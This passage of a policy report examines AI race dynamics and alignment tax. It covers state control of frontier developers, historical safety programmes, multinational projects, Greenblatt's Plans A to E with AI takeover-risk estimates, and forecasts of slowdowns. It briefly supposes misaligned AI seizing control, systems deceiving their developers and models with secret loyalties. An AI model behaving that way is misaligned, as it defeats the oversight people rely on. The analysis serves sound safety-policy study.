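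The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone, which reflects their belief that the winner would probably suffer a war, an uncontrolled AI or a dictatorship. A state that valued winning alone at 12 would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mostly about the value of winning alone, and neither side has a way to measure it.

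The danger of war exists even without nationalisation. If China is prepared to attack a data centre about to produce superintelligence, it has little reason to care whether the owner is OpenAI or the Pentagon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that any AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A state project would increase the danger by making American intentions plainer and putting more of the research in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

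### Whether a merger would free time for safety

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines merging Western AGI projects into one. The merged project would have no Western competitors, so it might have more time for safety. Pooling computing power might also lengthen its lead over China, but China might merge its own companies in response.

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that four American companies split the US total equally, three Chinese companies split China's equally, and the Chinese companies use all their computing power for research. The table shows roughly what share of its computing power an American developer would then need to match its largest Chinese rival.

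| | Three Chinese companies | One Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | 15% | 44% |
| One American project | 4% | 11% |

If only the Americans merge, the share falls from 15% to 4%. If the Chinese merge as well, it falls only to 11%, so most of the gain disappears. If China was going to pool its computing anyway, an American merger helps much more, because it cuts the share from 44% to 11%.

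In every case, though, the American developer could match its Chinese rival with less than half of its own computing. In this example, the four companies would have plenty of computing to spare for oversight if they weren't racing one another. A merger would free time for safety mainly by ending the race among American companies, and a law that limited them all equally could do much the same. Forethought thinks such regulation is feasible, which makes the merger less valuable than it looks.

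A merger would also remove some benefits of competition. Rival companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. Teams inside the merged project might still race each other. The project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the critical moment.

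Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be harmful overall. It thinks the risk of an AI takeover wouldn't fall much and the risk of a coup would rise, because no other company would have the expertise to notice secret loyalties in the project's models. Rules could limit the project's powers, but the project might ignore them once it was strong enough. Forethought stresses that all of this is very uncertain. A merger would probably still allow somewhat more time for safety, unless China responded strongly.

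### Moves towards state control in 2025 and 2026

No government has nationalised a frontier developer. The United States has tried several weaker kinds of control, often at cross purposes.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories. By July 2026 the agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The mission aims to speed up science with AI, so it resembles a research funding programme more than Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory. But the White House's tone is similar to Aschenbrenner's. Its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it.

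The government came closest to commandeering a frontier model in a dispute with Anthropic, described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It believed Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain if it didn't drop these limits within three days. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without them.

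Hegseth chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. A week later the Pentagon said the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The court wasn't asked to decide whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act. The episode shows that state direction doesn't necessarily mean more caution, since the state used its power to get rid of a precaution the company wanted.

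The government has also become involved in deciding when companies may release models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes a June order that set up classified tests of hacking ability and asked companies to give the government voluntary access up to 30 days before release. The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that had been testing models for safety. In August the White House decided to share its framework for vetting models with only a few companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), so outside researchers can't point out mistakes in the tests.

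In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which had no budget or legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the four, Emil Michael, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and written the memorandum against it. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. That kind of rule could replace a merger, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

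Some politicians would rather have the government own shares in AI companies than run the project. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in stock, while the industry talked of 1 to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). OpenAI suggested 5%, which Tom's Hardware valued at about $42.6 billion. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cut the company's value by a quarter, the public stake would lose more than $10 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) says Trump's interest in such stakes is profit, so a part-owned developer could easily face as much commercial pressure as before.

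Others want the state to keep out. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that demands for central control accompany every major new technology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation in June (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership only if the companies fail financially, when the state could turn them into national laboratories. The companies would be cheapest to buy at that point, and competition would already have eased.

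### How state programmes paid for safety

Earlier state programmes are the best evidence of how public bodies behave when safety conflicts with the schedule. However, none of these programmes built anything that could act by itself, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

**The Manhattan Project.** The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, at first to build one before Germany did. Some of the money paid for precautions. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, insisted on 2,004 fuel channels where the physicists had asked for 1,500. The extra channels seemed wasteful until September 1944, when an unexpected by-product began to stifle the chain reaction in the first reactor, and adding fuel to the spare channels allowed it to keep operating.

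The Manhattan Project usually skipped precautions that would have delayed the bomb. Hanford's operators processed spent fuel before most of its radioactive iodine had decayed, which released hundreds of thousands of curies of the iodine into the air, mostly in 1945. Secrecy also created hazards. The army hadn't told workers who purified uranium at Oak Ridge what it was for, so they didn't know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman later recounted that a visiting colleague spotted the danger, and that Los Alamos then insisted that the army explain it to the workers.

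By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project didn't slow down. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted a test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened, although the chief forecaster had objected to the weather and the army had not warned the families living downwind.

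NASA's Apollo programme cost about $25 billion and had a public deadline, the end of 1969. In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel, and it had flown its earlier capsules in pure oxygen without trouble. After the fire, it sent nobody into space for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, removed flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. George Low, who took over the spacecraft programme, recalled that his review board approved 1,341 changes in about two years.

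NASA still landed on the Moon five months before its deadline. The delay was easier to accept because the lunar lander and the Saturn V rocket were also late, and work on them continued while engineers rebuilt the capsule.

Although the space shuttle had no Soviet rival to beat, NASA voluntarily took on commercial pressure by promising that the shuttle would pay its way by launching satellites for customers. The agency hoped for 24 flights a year and managed nine in 1985. The presidential commission on the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 blamed pressure to keep up the schedule, and found that NASA had cut its safety staff. After the accident, NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the boosters and spent about $1.7 billion on a replacement shuttle, and President Reagan ended its commercial satellite business. In 2003 NASA lost *Columbia* and seven more astronauts, and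 investigators found that many of the old habits had returned.

The US Navy's nuclear programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover ran for more than thirty years, has operated reactors at sea since January 1955. The navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

Rickover gave up performance to achieve this. The second American nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which was expected to produce more power from a smaller machine but leaked and was hard to repair. In 1958 he had it replaced with a water-cooled reactor, the kind the navy has used ever since. Soviet designers kept using liquid metal and built submarines that could outrun any American one, but the Soviet fleet also had more accidents. A cooling failure on the water-cooled *K-19* killed eight men within weeks in 1961, another on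 the liquid-metal *K-27* killed nine in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten in 1985.

| Programme | Source of the deadline | Price it accepted for safety | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, then Potsdam | Spare reactor capacity, remote sites | Fallout and iodine releases |
| Apollo | A public promise and the Soviet Union | 20 months without crewed flights, after three deaths | The 1967 fire |
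| Space shuttle | Customers and promised savings | 32 months without flights, after seven deaths | *Challenger*, then *Columbia* |
| Naval reactors | The Soviet navy | Slower submarines, years of training and inspection | No harmful reactor accident reported |

Both navies belonged to states and they were rivals, so public ownership can't explain the difference between them. Rickover's office controlled each reactor from design to scrapping, chose and trained the crews, and could overrule anyone who wanted to sail too soon. It answered to the Energy Department (originally the Atomic Energy Commission) as well as the navy. When Rickover retired in 1982, the government set his successors' term at eight years, long enough for them to face the consequences of their own shortcuts. Self-interest also gave the office a reason to be careful, because one bad accident might have closed foreign ports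 to every American nuclear ship. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* held up the naval programme as a model for NASA, noting that it had trained more than 5,000 of its people on the lessons of NASA's earlier *Challenger* accident.

A government could copy much of this for AI by giving one office the final say on training runs, separating that office's budget from the schedule, and appointing its head for a long term. Two of Rickover's advantages would be harder to reproduce. His engineers knew how to test a reactor, and the navy could wait an extra year for a submarine without losing the Cold War. A project racing to superintelligence would have neither advantage, and in that respect it would be much more like the Manhattan Project than like Rickover's program.

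### Projects owned by several states

A multinational project tries to turn the foreign rival into a partner. The most radical proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. MAGIC's members would fund it jointly, share the benefits and ban everyone else in the world from developing advanced AI, though others could still build narrow systems. With no competitors, MAGIC could accept almost any alignment tax, but the proposal leaves open how governments would agree on the ban.

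Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from a shared research centre to a single world laboratory. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states. Each has one vote on its council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. A member can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. These rules suit physics, but a laboratory that published its methods for building superintelligence would help its competitors.

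Europe has just started a project along these lines. On 2 December 2026, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance European research on "sovereign" AI. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the European Future AI Lab has initial funding of over €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. It aims to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. If it succeeded, it would add a frontier developer to the race, but its initial funding is only about a hundredth of the yearly budget of a modern Apollo program, so it is unlikely to put much pressure on the leading developers soon.

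In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought looks for the best workable version of a multinational project. It has also studied Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a model. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and they wanted it to make money as well as succeed diplomatically. The United States was far ahead of its partners in the technology. That lead and the commercial aim make Intelsat a closer match for AI than CERN.

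Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment. At the start, Comsat, the company representing the United States, had 61%, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. Major decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, or 73.5% in all. Comsat could therefore block any major decision but could not pass one alone. Western Europe could also block one if it voted together, because everyone else had only 69.5%.

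| | MAGIC | CERN model | Early Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member states jointly | A council with one vote per state | Investors, by share |
| Who could veto a training run | Depends on voting rules that members would have to write | Usually no single state | The leading state, or a large enough group of others |
| Who pays | All members | Members, by national income | Members, by share, in return for income |
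| What holds members in | A ban on building advanced AI elsewhere | Access to machines that none could afford alone | Profits, access to the network and American control of launches |

The effect of a large-majority rule on safety depends on which decision the rule covers. If 73.5% had to approve each new training run, a cautious minority could insist on more checks, and a large alignment tax would be fairly easy to impose. That minority would have no such power if training continued by default and 73.5% had to vote to stop it. Paying members by results, as Intelsat did, would give them a reason to vote for speed.

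Intelsat also shows how a leader can keep its partners in a coalition, and how doing so can push them to become independent. Only the United States could launch large satellites for Western customers. When France and Germany built two of their own in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only if they weren't used commercially. This gave the Europeans a strong reason to develop their own rocket, Ariane. American control of advanced AI chips could hold a coalition together in the same way, until its partners learned to do without them. The Soviet Union set up a competing organisation in 1971 and joined Intelsat only in 1991, shortly before its own dissolution.

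Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. Aschenbrenner also wants allies in his project and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The precedent is discouraging because Congress largely ended the sharing in 1946, when the United States led and no longer needed help, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

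### The Baruch Plan

The closest anyone has come to putting a dangerous technology under common ownership was in 1946, when a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic operations, from uranium mining onwards. They had concluded that inspectors alone could never police national atomic industries, because a plant that made reactor fuel could also help make bombs. Under their plan, anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules simply by having it. A ban on large training runs outside MAGIC would make cheating easier to recognise for the same reason.

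Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would hand over its bombs and its knowledge in stages, once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them, then negotiate controls, and the veto would stay. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its own research while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviets expected the authority's majority to vote with Washington. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its atomic advantage in exchange for a promise.

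Neither government behaved as if it expected agreement. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The endorsement was useless without Soviet consent, and the plan failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

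Similar disputes would block an AI project that included both the United States and China. The United States would have to share its models, or at least control over them, while it was ahead. China would have to let inspectors into its data centres and accept that a council might outvote it. If both could veto punishments, neither could rely on the rules being enforced. A staged exchange might help, with China admitting inspectors to a few sites in return for access to some older models, but one country would still have to go first.

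Shared control would make a large alignment tax much easier to accept if the members included every country near the frontier, since none of them could gain by skipping precautions. But a shared project would be harder to agree on than a pause. The United States and China would need all the chip counting and inspection that a pause requires, and would also have to agree on voting, funding and access to the models. A project limited to American allies would be easier to set up and could end the race among them, but the Chinese government would see it as a larger American project.

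## Forecasts of whether competitive pressure will ease

A verified pause or a shared project would let developers accept a very large alignment tax. A few forecasters have estimated how likely such relief from competition is, but most of them already worry about AI, several work together, and none has a long record of predicting treaties. Their estimates are therefore more useful for seeing which disagreements matter than for settling how likely a slowdown is.

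### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. In his scheme, the less they will give up, the less time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
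| A | Governments, cooperating closely across borders | About ten years of slow, controlled progress with heavy investment in safety |
| B | The US government | One to three years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, taken out of the company's own lead |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power for safety, with little support from above |
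| E | Almost nobody | Hardly any safety work, so the priority is to build political will |

Under Plans C and D, safety staff prepare for a *handoff*, when AI systems take over managing further AI development. Under Plan C, the handoff would be quick and possibly "janky". Under Plan D, the team first tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and hopes to make the handoff plausibly safe.

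Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. On those figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points.

### How likely each plan is

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors revised the scheme for *AI 2040*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, keeping the letters but changing some of the definitions. Plan B now includes sabotaging China's AI programme. A new Plan C+ uses American regulation to gain at least two months, while in Plan C the leading company slows down for at least one month without that regulation. Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, while Plan E covers anything less.

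Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the odds that five of the six authors gave for each plan, and Eli Lifland's estimates of how each would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029. The last column below multiplies the midpoint of the odds by Lifland's risk estimate. It is only a rough guide because it combines five people's odds with one person's risk estimates.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Takeover risk if it does | Contribution to the overall risk |
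|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | 3–15% | 28% | 2.5 points |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% | 5.8 points |
| C+: American regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 9.1 points |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% | 28.1 points |

The contributions add up to about 54 points, and Plan D accounts for half of them. The remaining outcomes, including the Plan S shutdown, have about a tenth of the probability and would add a little more. Plan D contributes the most even if the true values are elsewhere within these ranges, because it contributes 19 points at the bottom of its range and no other plan contributes more than 14 at the top.

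All five authors rate Plan D as the most likely path. Thomas Larsen gives it 50%, Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Four of the five therefore put more than 50% on the other outcomes combined, though these include Plan E.

These odds also serve as rough forecasts of several conditions examined above. Plan C is a company using its lead, Plan C+ is a law that binds American companies, and Plan A is a deal between states. In the Plan B scenario, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project, so its 8 to 15% is the closest of these odds to a forecast of nationalisation. Rodriguez and Cox give a slightly higher range for Plan A, 5 to 20%, but their range covers Plan A "or something like it".

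A deal could also come too late. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach one in 2029, under a new American president, but Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), finds the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. If Lee is right, the table's estimates of takeover risk are far too high and developers have much less to gain from delay.

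### Why Greenblatt favours work on Plans C and D

Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that people should mainly try to make Plans C and D go better, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a critical role. His 2026 estimates help explain why. He now puts the takeover risk under Plan D at about 45% and the odds of Plan D at 28%, so Plan D contributes 12.6 percentage points of overall risk. If safety teams cut the risk under Plan D by a fifth, overall risk would fall by about 2.5 points, and they would not need to persuade any government.

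The other way to help is to make a better plan more likely, but the authors disagree about which plan to aim for. The table compares Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's views. The authors' individual estimates for Plan A range from 19 to 30%.

| | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk under Plan D | 45% | 90% |
| Takeover risk under Plan C | About 20% | About 70% |
| Takeover risk under Plan A | 19–30% | 19–30% |
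| Reduction from moving from D to C | 25 points | 20 points |
| Reduction from moving from D to A | 15–26 points | 60–71 points |

For Greenblatt, getting one responsible company to use up its lead would reduce the risk about as much as a deal with China would, and it looks easier to achieve. For Kokotajlo, Plan C barely helps, so it makes sense to campaign for a deal even if the odds are poor. They differ mainly on how much a careful company could do in a few months. (The estimates come from different parts of *AI 2040* and rest on slightly different assumptions, so small differences between them mean little.)

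The range for Plan A is also much higher than the 7% Greenblatt gave in 2025. He may not have changed his mind, because the later version of Plan A is a specific deal that can fail in specific ways. In July 2026, Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for, partly because a half-finished version would still be useful.

Plan C needs a leader with at least two months to spare, which has become a clearer problem since 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) assumed that the leading companies would be three to nine months apart, but when the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found a gap of zero to two months. Plan C also needs a chief executive who is willing to lose the lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers the extreme version, in which a responsible company stops improving its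 models, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety methods. The roadmap finds this quite unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company, because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. But the odds in these tables depend mostly on what presidents and chief executives will do when they are frightened, and predicting that is a different skill from predicting a year of AI progress.

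### Earlier forecasts checked against 2026

Some of the older forecasts have reached their deadlines. The table separates probabilities from assumptions and opinions, which are harder to score.

| Expectation | Kind | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause in all training above some size before 2026 | Probability, 2.5% | None did, but OpenAI partly stopped training twice in 2026 |
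| Three or more frontier companies jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026 | Probability, 10% | Companies made a conditional promise in Seoul in 2024 |
| Developers must report large training runs by 2026 | Probability, 15% | The United States required it in 2023 and dropped it in 2025 |
| The leading companies are three to nine months apart | Assumption in a scenario | Zero to two months apart in 2025 |
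| Whoever leads the race will not slow down alone | Opinion, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted delays of weeks |

The first two probabilities come from Metaculus (2024), a website that combines its users' forecasts. Eighty-five people answered the question about a pause, which opened in March 2024, and they were right to think it unlikely. But 2.5% over the 22 months until the deadline is only about 1.4% a year. OpenAI's partial pauses and Anthropic's delay of a single run in 2026 don't clearly meet the wording of the question, but they would have badly surprised anyone who assumed the 2.5% still held. One such year can't establish that forecasters are too sceptical, but it suggests that odds from a quiet period are of little use for predicting what companies will do after an accident.

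In the Seoul promise of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. The promise is hard to evaluate because it constrained capabilities only as far as each company chose.

The third probability comes from a 2023 workshop described in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI*. On average, only five or six people answered each question. They gave compulsory reporting of large training runs a 15% chance by 2026. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, so the forecasters had underestimated how quickly a government could act. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a developer that had counted on the rule to restrain its rivals would have lost that protection within fifteen months. The forecasters also gave limits on computing capacity a 15% chance by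 2027, and the United States still has none. They gave chips with compulsory software that tracks their use a 7% chance by 2028.

Better forecasting questions are now available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would ease competition only if it also applied to rivals. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 51% chance that some company will release a frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluation is one of the cheapest precautions a developer can take, so these forecasters presumably think it even less likely that every company will take expensive ones.

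*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions about institutions. In its scenario, an insider leaks evidence in October 2027 that the leading company's AI is misaligned, and the government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee votes to keep racing in one ending, while in the other it slows down and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from the other American companies to the leader. These dates are still ahead, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed it had assumed.

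So far, though, the government has behaved differently. OpenAI itself published an account of its July accident, and officials did not take a seat in its management. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove two limits on Claude. *AI 2027* seems to have been right that officials would turn to emergency powers but too hopeful, at least in its better ending, about how they would use them.

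The accidents of 2026 have led to an accord without penalties and bills that have not passed, rather than the binding rules some people expected a frightening accident to bring. At least one company has slowed down on its own, which others thought none would do, though the longest delay so far is six weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would use a disaster to argue for faster work on defences. OpenAI instead responded first by stopping some of its training, but within a month it released the model that may have critical hacking ability.

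### Public opinion and Washington

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found the same pattern in each. It also reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

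Public opinion could lead to a slowdown in at least three ways. People might turn against AI over ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, deepfakes and dangers to children, and elect politicians who restrict it. Officials might come to fear AI itself, perhaps after an accident. Or a security establishment might decide that superintelligence would threaten the state no matter who built it, which is what Katzke and Futerman hope their argument will achieve. Nobody has estimated the probability of any of these.

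Local opposition to data centers has gone furthest. Political Wire, in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), reports that the industry lost almost all of the 41 local measures held in ten states on 3 November. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Blocking data centers for those reasons makes computing scarcer without making anyone use it more safely. It could also raise the alignment tax, because a company short of chips gives up more research for every chip it moves to oversight.

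The other two routes depend on what officials conclude as they learn more. A government that pays little attention to superintelligence might still regulate AI for ordinary reasons, and one that fully understood the danger might seek a deal. The worst case may be a government in between, which has grasped how powerful the technology could be but sees China as the main threat. The US government looked close to that in 2026, when Trump treated the American lead over China as a reason to keep going. Simply getting officials to take superintelligence more seriously could therefore backfire on people who want a slowdown, because officials convinced only of its power may speed up development.

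Congress could change course before the president does, because the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar now calls a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Trump could veto either measure, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Polls are also a poor guide to how much people would give up to slow AI, because people who tell pollsters it is moving too fast may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

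### What falling share prices would do

Investors may slow the race before politicians do. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. calculated that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about financing and whether spending on AI would pay off.

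A long slump could ease the pressure. Companies would buy fewer chips and start fewer large training runs, and some would merge or give up, leaving fewer rivals. If investors decided that the biggest payoff was still many years off, steady earnings would matter more than finishing first, and in the model by Han, Pereira and colleagues most developers then take precautions. Chips would become cheaper, and so would checking a model's work. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing makes identical developers safer when safety gets much harder to achieve as capability grows. A slump that raised the cost of financing while lowering the price of chips would have opposing effects on safety.

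A sharp fall in funding is more likely to increase competitive pressure at first. A company that needs to raise money within a year has to show investors a better model or more revenue, and a safety team produces neither. Its managers may also take more risks if they fear running out of cash before they reach their goal. Some rivals would be less affected. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising profits, and a Chinese laboratory with state support might keep its funding, so a careful company that depends on investors could be the first to fall behind.

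Anthropic announced its six-week delay during the slump, so falling prices don't rule out such sacrifices. But it had just raised a record sum in its share sale, so the delay is weaker evidence of what a company about to sell shares would do.

### Cheap methods or expensive ones

Researchers have to decide now which oversight methods to develop, without knowing how much time or money developers will later be willing to spend on them. The argument for methods that need few resources is that if racing companies spend about 1% of their resources on safety, as in Plan D, they won't use a method that needs 10%. Lifland estimates that Plan D would allow about 200 researcher-years of safety work before AI becomes capable of taking over, compared with a million under Plan A. Methods that need few resources would also be useful under every other plan, and rivals might adopt them without a law or a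 treaty.

People who prefer high-tax alignment methods can reply that low-tax ones may not work on systems that are trying to deceive their developers. A low-tax method could then do harm by reassuring managers and regulators who might otherwise have demanded more.

The earlier table gives rough figures for comparing methods with a small alignment tax to those with a large one. A small-tax method that cut the takeover risk by a tenth under every plan would lower the total risk by about 5.4 points. A large-tax method that developers used under Plans A, B, C+ and C, but not under D, would have to cut the risk in those four by about a fifth to lower the total as much. If developers could use it only under Plans A and B, it would have to cut the risk there by about two-thirds. So large-tax methods can be worth developing even if racing remains the most likely outcome, as long as they fit into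 the month or two that a slowdown under Plan C or C+ might bring.

Most of today's expensive alignment proposals don't fit into a short pause. Competitive pressure eased suddenly in 2026, but not for long. OpenAI's second pause took at most 11 days, too short to design, test and staff a new form of oversight. In the earlier example, 10,000 experts could check a tenth of a model's training answers in five weeks, just within a delay like Anthropic's, but only if the company had already found and trained them and tried the procedure on another model. Preparing for a short pause mostly means recruiting people, writing procedures and measuring costs, none of which requires a slowdown.

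Researchers could also work on making competitive pressure more likely to ease. The alignment roadmap suggests using AI systems to improve the devices and methods that inspectors would need for a deal with China, and to demonstrate dangers to unconvinced governments. Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious before negotiations begin. Greenblatt's figures support this kind of work less than Kokotajlo's do, because Greenblatt expects a company acting alone to achieve almost as much as a deal would.

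Methods with a low alignment tax deserve most of the effort, because Plan D is the most likely path and a developer can use them whatever happens. But researchers need not choose strictly between low-tax and high-tax methods if the same method can run at more than one level. In the earlier example, a company that has experts check 1% of its training answers during the race spends about 3.5% more. That experience prepares it to check 10% when an accident, a new law or a worried board gives it six weeks. A method that works only when a developer can spend years on it would be useful only under Plan A and perhaps Plan B.
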